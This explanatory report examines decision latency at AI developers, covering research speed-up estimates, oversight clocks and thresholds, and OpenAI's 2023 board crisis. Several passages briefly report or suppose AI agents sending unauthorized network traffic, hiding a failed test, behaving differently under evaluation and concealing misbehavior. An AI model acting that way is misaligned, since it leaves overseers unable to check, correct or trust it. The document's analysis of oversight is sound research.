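# Organizational decision latency when AI progress outpaces boards, committees and regulators

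## What decision latency is and how to measure it

Decision latency is the time between the first available sign of a problem and an action that takes effect. Every organization has some, but it has become a particular concern at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), where AI tools speed up the research while the people who oversee it still wait for meetings to make decisions.

Boards of S&P 500 companies met 7.1 times on average in 2025, and 32% met five times or fewer, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 US Board Index*. Five evenly spaced meetings a year are more than ten weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, nearly two months after the general release of GPT-5.6, as the technology site Thurrott reported in *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. A board on that schedule could miss a whole generation of models between two meetings.

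The comparison is rough because OpenAI is not a listed company and directors also talk outside formal meetings. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* (2025) cites a survey in which 40% of boards held monthly or weekly calls between meetings. These calls keep directors informed but do not by themselves produce decisions.

Whether a delay does harm depends on the decision window, the time during which an action can still change the outcome. A board can take a month if the window is a year, but even an hour is too long for an engineer with a ten-minute window. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot update weeks later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), points out that a company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.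 The window for deciding whether to publish them therefore closes at release.

### Where the time goes

Latency is the sum of five stages.

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | a sign exists, for example in a log | a person or a monitoring system picks it up |
| Recognition | someone has the sign in front of them | someone understands what it means |
| Escalation | someone understands the problem | the matter reaches a person or body with power to act |
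| Deliberation | that person or body has the matter | they decide |
| Execution | they have decided | the action takes effect |

A remedy for delay at one stage may not reduce delay at another. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized network traffic from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) during internal training and tests. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who can control the pace of AI, reports that they did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). A faster board would not have shortened this two-month delay in recognition, because nobody yet knew there was anything to put before a board.

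Procedure tends to lengthen the later stages. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) argues that each added layer of review slows intervention and makes it less clear who must escalate and who may intervene, a condition it calls "authority paralysis". This is a proposition based on older research into accidents and high-pressure work. The paper suggests a mechanism to look for but doesn't measure its effect.

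Measuring all five stages requires six timestamps. The first, which marks the earliest sign of a problem, is the hardest to get because investigators usually find that sign only later, in the logs. A problem that nobody noticed has no recorded latency, so an average drawn from known incidents probably makes the organization look faster than it is. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) proposes related measures for robots run by general AI models, including reporting latency and institutional response time, but leaves the measuring to future pilot projects.

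### Who decides

Executives run the company from day to day, so they can usually act soonest. They are also responsible for its revenue and competitive position, and a stop hurts both.

The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can overrule management. Most directors are outsiders with other work (86% are independent in Spencer Stuart's index), and they depend on executives for much of what they know. Only 11% of the boards in the index had a separate risk committee.

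Company safety committees compare test results with the safety framework, the company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Some can hold a release, while others can only advise against it. They face questions like the one raised by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety testing after finding that its hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in the company's framework, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

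Outside evaluators are specialists who test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes while working inside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that they can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

Regulators can compel a company to act, within their own borders and where a law gives them the power. According to Bengio and colleagues, most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it law. Regulators also start late, because developers hold most of the evidence and keep much of it private.

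### How much happens during a delay

A simple product gives a first estimate of what a delay costs:

progress during the delay = research speed-up × length of the delay

The research speed-up is how many times faster research moves with AI help than without it. If, for illustration, research moves 5 times faster and a decision takes 90 days, researchers make 5 × 90 = 450 days of ordinary progress in that time. To limit this to 90 days of ordinary progress, the organization would have to act within 18 days.

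The product assumes that the speed-up stays constant. If it rose steadily from 5 to 7 over the same 90 days, the average would be 6 and the total 540 days. The product also applies a single speed-up to all research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological development into less than a decade, with the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. Drug development and particle physics would gain less because they depend on slow or expensive experiments. A delay in deciding on a new training method may therefore matter far more than an equally long delay over a new drug.

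The amount of progress also doesn't measure danger. Those 450 days might bring better safety methods, or one dangerous capability in the first week and nothing notable afterward. The product applies only if work continues while people decide. If the default is to pause until someone approves the next step, the affected research makes no progress during the delay, and the result is lost time instead.

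AI may also speed up decision-making. According to the 2025 paper, very capable AI advisers could help a good deal, but the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions will probably remain the limit.

### When to let someone stop without asking

An organization can cut escalation and deliberation to almost nothing by giving one person on duty the power to stop. The price is that this person will sometimes stop work for no reason. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the loss avoided by not waiting for a senior body, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once is the better choice if

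p × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, B is 100 and C is 2, both in the same unit. The left side is 0.05 × 100 = 5 and the right side is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person should stop, even though 19 out of 20 such alarms are false. The break-even chance of the alarm being real is C ÷ (B + C), or about 2%.

B covers only the damage that waiting would add. If the board can meet within the hour and the window is a week, B is close to zero and there is little reason to delegate. If the window closes before the board can meet, B is the entire avoidable loss.

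Whether to stop immediately depends on whether the harm and the stop can be undone. Setting B at 100 suits a lasting harm, such as the publication of dangerous weights. If the company could repair most of the damage next week, waiting might add a loss of only 10. The left side would then fall to 0.5, and the person on duty should wait for better evidence. Now suppose the harm is lasting but the stop is also permanent, such as deleting a model, and a needless stop causes a loss of 200. The comparison becomes 5 against 190, and stopping makes sense only if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds two in three. On these numbers, a company should grant the power to pause quite freely but let only senior people take destructive actions.

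The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI often fall on outsiders, while a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. If a company counts only a tenth of the 100 as its own loss, the same alarm gives an expected loss of 0.5 from continuing against 1.9 from stopping, so it continues. The rule also treats each alarm separately. After nineteen needless stops, colleagues may ignore the twentieth alarm or management may withdraw the power to stop, and C includes neither cost.

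### The pacing problem

Lawyers encountered this mismatch long before the current AI boom. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the pacing problem. He told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In 2011, Marchant attributed the gap to two causes. Legislators tend to write rules for current technology and make no provision for change. The institutions that could revise those rules have also grown slower, because agencies must complete ever more analysis before they can issue a regulation. Courts are no quicker. When a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct in 2001, it was judging events that were six years old.

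The European Union's AI Act shows how AI progress can outpace lawmaking. As Tekla Emborg describes in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the first draft, from 2021, did not define general-purpose AI, and lawmakers were still fighting over how to treat the most capable models in the last weeks of negotiation in 2023. Emborg sees two possible solutions, faster oversight or slower technology, and concentrates on the first. One way to speed up oversight is to let the European Commission amend parts of the law without a full legislative procedure. That saves time but somewhat weakens democratic legitimacy, although the Parliament and the Council can object to such amendments or take the power back.

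Bengio and colleagues similarly note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when a model answers, which such a threshold does not count. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed.

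Some writers see merit in slow decisions. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can be transformed in the years Congress may take to act, but he grants that governments hold grave powers and usually should not use them hastily. Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that the law should not chase technology at all. His reasons are that legislators cannot foresee where a technology is going, that rushed rules protect the incumbents who help to write them, and that general law on fraud, contracts and injury already covers most of what AI can do wrong.

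That is a serious argument against hurried statutes, but it is a weaker answer to decision latency, because courts that award damages mostly act after the harm. Acting afterward may be good enough when money can repair the loss, but it offers little to someone who has to decide this week whether a training run should continue.

### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) to show whether checking keeps up with building. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to review what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. The team fixes the contents of the review beforehand. The paper avoids the phrase "time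 to understand" because a team can finish its review without fully understanding the model.

Suppose a company builds a model every 60 days and one team needs 90 days to check each. The team finishes checking the first model 90 days after it is ready. Each later review starts further behind, and the fourth ends 180 days after the fourth model is ready. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but the company would still finish building its second model before anyone had finished checking the first.

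Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the unresolved safety findings that a company carries from one model into work on the next. They consider this debt the main thing to monitor and warn against treating the ratio of the two clocks as a measure of safety. A review's length does not determine its quality, and checking need not, in principle, take less time than training. Each company would therefore also publish in advance a rule on what it must complete before its next major step.

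The proposal is untested, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. They expect companies to game the numbers, for instance by starting the building clock late, so they want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks. The clocks also leave out part of decision latency, because time to check ends with a finding and excludes the time needed to escalate it, decide and act.

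The time needed to check results matters most for plans that leave alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, to future AI. At a speed-up of 5, AI researchers would produce a year's worth of results in about ten weeks. People would then have to judge whether those results were sound enough to rely on before the next model's training began. Tests may not be enough to decide this. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed.

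## How much faster AI could make research, and what limits it

The examples so far used speed-ups of fivefold or more as illustrations. The best available measurement, from late 2026, shows one company improving its models about twice as fast as before. Researchers disagree about whether the speed-up will stay near twofold or climb toward tenfold, and the answer determines how much review procedures would have to change.

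### What the companies have measured

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI published these estimates on November 18 in *Research acceleration* (2026). Success varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

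OpenAI had explained its method in an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, grouped tasks by how long a person would probably take, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. The rates therefore cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and whose outcomes were clear enough to score. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, the mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

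Other figures measure activity. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000 a day. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to have frontier agents for three months. Yet the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

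Anthropic's June 2026 figures on code come from a company post about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Engineers also shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

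Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has examined what an eightfold rise in code implies for research. If the rest of a researcher's job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. For example, suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even if coding took no time, the other work would fill the week once code output had doubled. An eightfold rise means that coding used to fill at least seven-eighths of the week, that AI sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code came with little extra research, and the count alone doesn't show which.

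By September, Anthropic had a more direct measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by how long they would take a human and relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

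### An outside estimate

None of these figures measures a research speed-up. METR came closest to measuring one, with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They tracked the company's models on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

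The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The index covers well-specified tasks, so it may be a poor guide to research with vaguer goals, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum scores on many of the index's benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check much of the conclusion.

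Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods that use it. If each used to add one unit of growth a year, the total was two. To reach four while compute still adds one, better methods must add three. Cotra's range for this step is a speed-up of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, then

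extra labor needed = (speed-up in methods)²

which gives 2² = 4 to 3² = 9 times as much labor. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra settles on roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12.

METR has distrusted numbers of that last kind. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026), it objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the survey's sample size and framing and the difficulty people have in estimating such gains. Even if the figure of 12 is right, it describes labor. A company can have a tenfold gain in labor and a twofold gain in progress in the same month, and the formula for progress during a delay uses only the gain in progress.

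### The feedback argument

The case for much higher speed-ups rests on a loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three steps:

1. A better model supplies more research labor.
2. More labor increases total research effort, provided that there is enough computing power to test the ideas.
3. More effort produces a better model, which supplies still more labor.

When AI helps build its successors, progress can speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on how quickly discoveries become harder. If one generation of models takes 12 months to build and each generation cuts the time for the next by a fifth, the first three take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, and an endless series would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Physical limits would end the series long before that, but progress would still be increasingly concentrated in the later months. If discoveries become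 harder exactly as fast as AI speeds up the search, every generation takes 12 months. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows even when AI does all the work.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, now expects progress to accelerate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

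The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, changed little. Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher sooner than the other forecasters did, still gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. METR's assessment was the largest single reason the forecasters changed their dates in November. They calculated that it implied a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, and even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a figure that high by November at under 4%. They then tried several ways of projecting the date.

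| What the method projects | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rise in models' research judgment, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI multiplies their labor | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing boost to software research from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
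| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on METR's estimate and on data from Anthropic. Further acceleration would bring the dates forward, but most of the simple projections leave it out. Staff reports, on the other hand, may be too optimistic. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and acknowledge that there may be errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They cannot firmly explain why their model missed the acceleration. The forecasters changed their forecasts this much largely because of one redacted assessment, so they could reverse the change after the next one.

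### What could hold research back

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Agents can propose a thousand training methods in an afternoon, but testing them takes chips that other projects also need. OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as others are removed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds the difficulty of fitting AI tools into real work. Davidson raises the possibility that some important methods only show their value in very large models, so experiments on small models would miss them, however many the agents ran.

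Experiments also take time. Suppose a 100-day project includes 20 days of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the other 80 days of work ten times faster, the project still takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast AI could raise that only to 5. Outside computing, the waits are longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic concedes even self-improving AI could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections earlier than a constitution allows.

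As agents take over the tasks they do well, researchers spend more of their time on the rest. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at, or needed help with, about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length over the previous six months, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

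People still have to check the results. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers work faster than people, which gives reviewers more experiments, code and decisions to check. AI's errors may also be harder to notice, and a company that employs fewer human researchers has fewer people to look for them. For example, The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated mathematics on October 6 and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

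### How far the replies go

The measured doubling partly rebuts the objection about computing power. Davidson argues that if a lack of chips made extra labor nearly useless, as some economists suppose, Anthropic could not have doubled its pace mostly through labor. Davidson still finds it plausible that a lack of chips will limit progress later, and so regards the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate research but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

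Researchers can partly work around long experiments by running more of them at once and ending the bad ones early. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, though they also had more computing power than the year before. Poor performance on particular tasks is an even weaker objection to the idea that AI could speed up research, because OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

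AI can help with checking too. Chan and colleagues note that agents leave far more complete records of their work than people do, and that companies can monitor agents continuously. Automated checking works best in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language. Most research has no equivalent test, so a reviewer must still decide whether an experiment measured the right thing.

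These limits make a sustained tenfold speed-up in overall progress doubtful for now, but they don't undo the doubling. Checking limits research only when people wait for it. A company can keep its pace by building on unchecked results and letting its backlog of unreviewed work grow, but then the bottleneck doesn't protect anyone.

### Results that would force a decision

Unlike most research results, a model crossing a capability threshold requires action from a board. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes such a threshold for research speed. In Cotra's paraphrase of the July version, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast,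 Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version and considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the just over sixteen weeks between those dates, research at double speed would make more than seven months of ordinary progress. A threshold is useful for triggering a stop, a review or a report only if somebody must rule promptly on a reading of 1.97, just under double speed.

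On August 7, OpenAI confined work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for models of that class fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The decision quickly restricted work on the model but did little to slow research as a whole.

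If a company finds from its logs that a research agent hid a failed test, it has to decide whether to stop the agent and which of the agent's earlier results it can still trust. During a two-week review, or ten working days, agents working at OpenAI's October rate would add 57 workdays of output per researcher. Chan and colleagues warn that models' attempts to hide misbehavior could make it hard to know whether safety is improving at all. They recommend that companies track incidents in which AI subverts the research process.

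Good news can be as urgent as bad news. Suppose a company had AI agents do alignment research on small models, and within days the agents reduced several measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using methods that scored better than any people had proposed.

These agents would have succeeded on problems where results could be scored. If the company considered using one of their methods in its next frontier model, it would have to judge without a score whether the method still worked in a much larger model, and whether it removed the failure or only taught the model to pass the test. Waiting for a thorough answer could mean training the next model without a useful safety method, while adopting the method early could give false confidence.

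AI can help with only part of judging which research ideas are sound. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. But safety is harder to measure than benchmark performance, and The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's own researchers still criticize agents' research judgment. Agents could therefore produce promising alignment methods faster than anyone can tell which ones are sound.

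### Decision times at different speed-ups

The table applies the formula for progress during a delay to three common decision times, assuming the speed-up is constant and research continues while people decide. A speed-up of 3 is the top of the range that METR said would not surprise it. A speed-up of 10 in overall progress remains hypothetical. The last two columns show how soon each decision would have to take effect to keep progress during the delay no greater than it would be without AI.

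| Decision | Ordinary progress at speed-up 1 | At 3 | At 10 | Time allowed at 3 | Time allowed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week committee review | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 20 weeks | 4.7 days | 1.4 days |
| Quarterly board, full three-month wait | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 1 month | 9 days |
| Two-year law | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years | 8 months | 10 weeks |

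## OpenAI's board in November 2023: deciding without the facts

The time limits in that table matter only if decision-makers learn of a problem. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted what he told them. The dismissal took effect immediately and lasted four days.

### From the dismissal to the return

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial business, and its board governed both. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three held no shares. They were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

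On Friday, November 17, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that after a "deliberative review process" the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition". They also expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentioned reports of three more departures, including research director Jakub Pachocki's.

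In the days that followed, executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. According to Sutskever's later testimony, Toner replied that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Sutskever also recalled a brief discussion that weekend of a merger with the rival company Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

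Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman (Fortune, 2024). By Monday, Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. It was also discussing taking on most of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated in a text message to Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included, according to court documents reported in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). Employees could therefore threaten to leave with a good chance of getting jobs at Microsoft and being paid for their shares.

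Sutskever then changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. On Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Of the four directors who had removed them, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Nadella's role in Altman's reinstatement is still disputed. He testified in 2026 that Microsoft had never demanded it and had only tried to steady OpenAI while preparing to hire its people if necessary. A lawyer for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who was suing both companies, called Nadella instrumental (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

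### What the directors say they did not know

Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, she testified that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, The Verge). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned. Musk's lawyers also represented Zilis, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point.

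The directors learned by chance that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. The fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI gave those companies engineering help. Over dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured. He emailed the board and some executives to find out, and Altman's ownership came out in the replies. Toner testified that this troubled the directors because Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

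McCauley agreed under oath that at least six incidents had contributed to the dismissal. Three concerned what Altman had said or omitted about whether products had passed safety review. The others were the unannounced launch of ChatGPT, Altman's delay in agreeing to a safety expert as a new director, and a claim that McCauley had wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley said was false.

### How they gathered evidence

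Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with concerns about Altman. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. After several directors left for other reasons, the board had such a majority.

The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo. He sent it only to them, and not to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he knew about them. He used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own (The Verge, 2026).

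Sutskever had not checked much of the memo. He told the lawyers he had believed Murati and that it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the people named in it. One section concerned the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but when a lawyer asked whether the model had gone through that review, Sutskever did not know. He had suggested people the directors might want to interview but could not say whether anyone had followed up. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

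Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she had wanted Altman back in 2023 because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she said that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted. The directors had relied on Murati's evidence and put her in charge, but within days she supported reversing their decision.

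### Altman's account and the outside review

Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He said he had held the startup fund position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares, and that he had never received any money from the fund (Lopatto, 2026). His account addresses the suspicion that he profited from the fund, but it doesn't explain why the directors had to find out about it from a dinner conversation.

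In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilize the company.

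Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said the old board had acted in good faith, the Daily Journal reported. Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

WilmerHale found that safety was not the reason for the board's decision, yet half of McCauley's list concerns safety approvals. The two accounts are compatible if the directors worried that they could not rely on what they heard about safety, whether or not any product was dangerous. A board in that position cannot tell a safe release from an unsafe one, so WilmerHale's finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The board's claim of a "deliberative review process" is harder to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that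 there was no full inquiry, although WilmerHale considered the board's statement accurate.

### What the later testimony changed

Before the lawsuit, outsiders had the board's one-sentence reason, Toner's interview and OpenAI's summary. The testimony added specific incidents that made the directors' distrust easier to understand. It also showed how much of the evidence came from Murati and that Sutskever had not verified parts of it, which made the board's method harder to defend.

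The witnesses testified more than a year after the events, in a case where Musk's side wanted Altman to look dishonest and OpenAI's side wanted the dismissal to look careless. Both sides also chose which questions to ask. Sutskever's admissions about his memo are among the more credible parts of the testimony, because they hurt his own reputation.

The testimony also raised doubts about the review. McCauley was concerned that Taylor, whom Altman had earlier proposed as a director, might not be impartial. Zilis complained that the public had never learned what WilmerHale found. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or of Larry Summers, the other new director.

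Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors, because the court didn't have to decide that to rule on Musk's claims.

### Why boards know less than executives

Economists describe the relationship between a board and a chief executive as a principal-agent problem. The board (the principal) depends on the executive (the agent), who does the work, knows more about it and may want something different. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) made the idea central to the study of companies by applying it to owners and managers.

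Executives know more than directors and also prepare most of what the board reads. Directors can ask about anything left out only if they already suspect it exists. OpenAI's directors could have asked in the fall of 2022 whether the company was about to launch a chatbot, but they had no particular reason to. They asked about the startup fund only after D'Angelo's dinner.

This can happen without dishonesty. An executive with forty decisions to report and two hours of the board's time has to leave most of them out, and may sincerely think a launch is routine. The directors can't tell an honest omission from a deliberate one until they find out what was missing.

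Asking tougher questions can leave a board with less information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors its chief executive. An executive who confides in the directors gets better advice but also gives them grounds to intervene. Executives may therefore be less willing to confide in a stricter board, so under some conditions a friendlier board serves shareholders better.

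For example, suppose an executive values the board's advice on a plan at 10 and would lose 100 if the board blocked the plan. A lenient board would block it one time in twenty, so the expected loss from telling the board about it is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the executive tells the board. A strict board would block it one time in five, which raises the expected loss to 20. That is more than the advice is worth, so the executive says nothing, and the strict board learns less than the lenient one.

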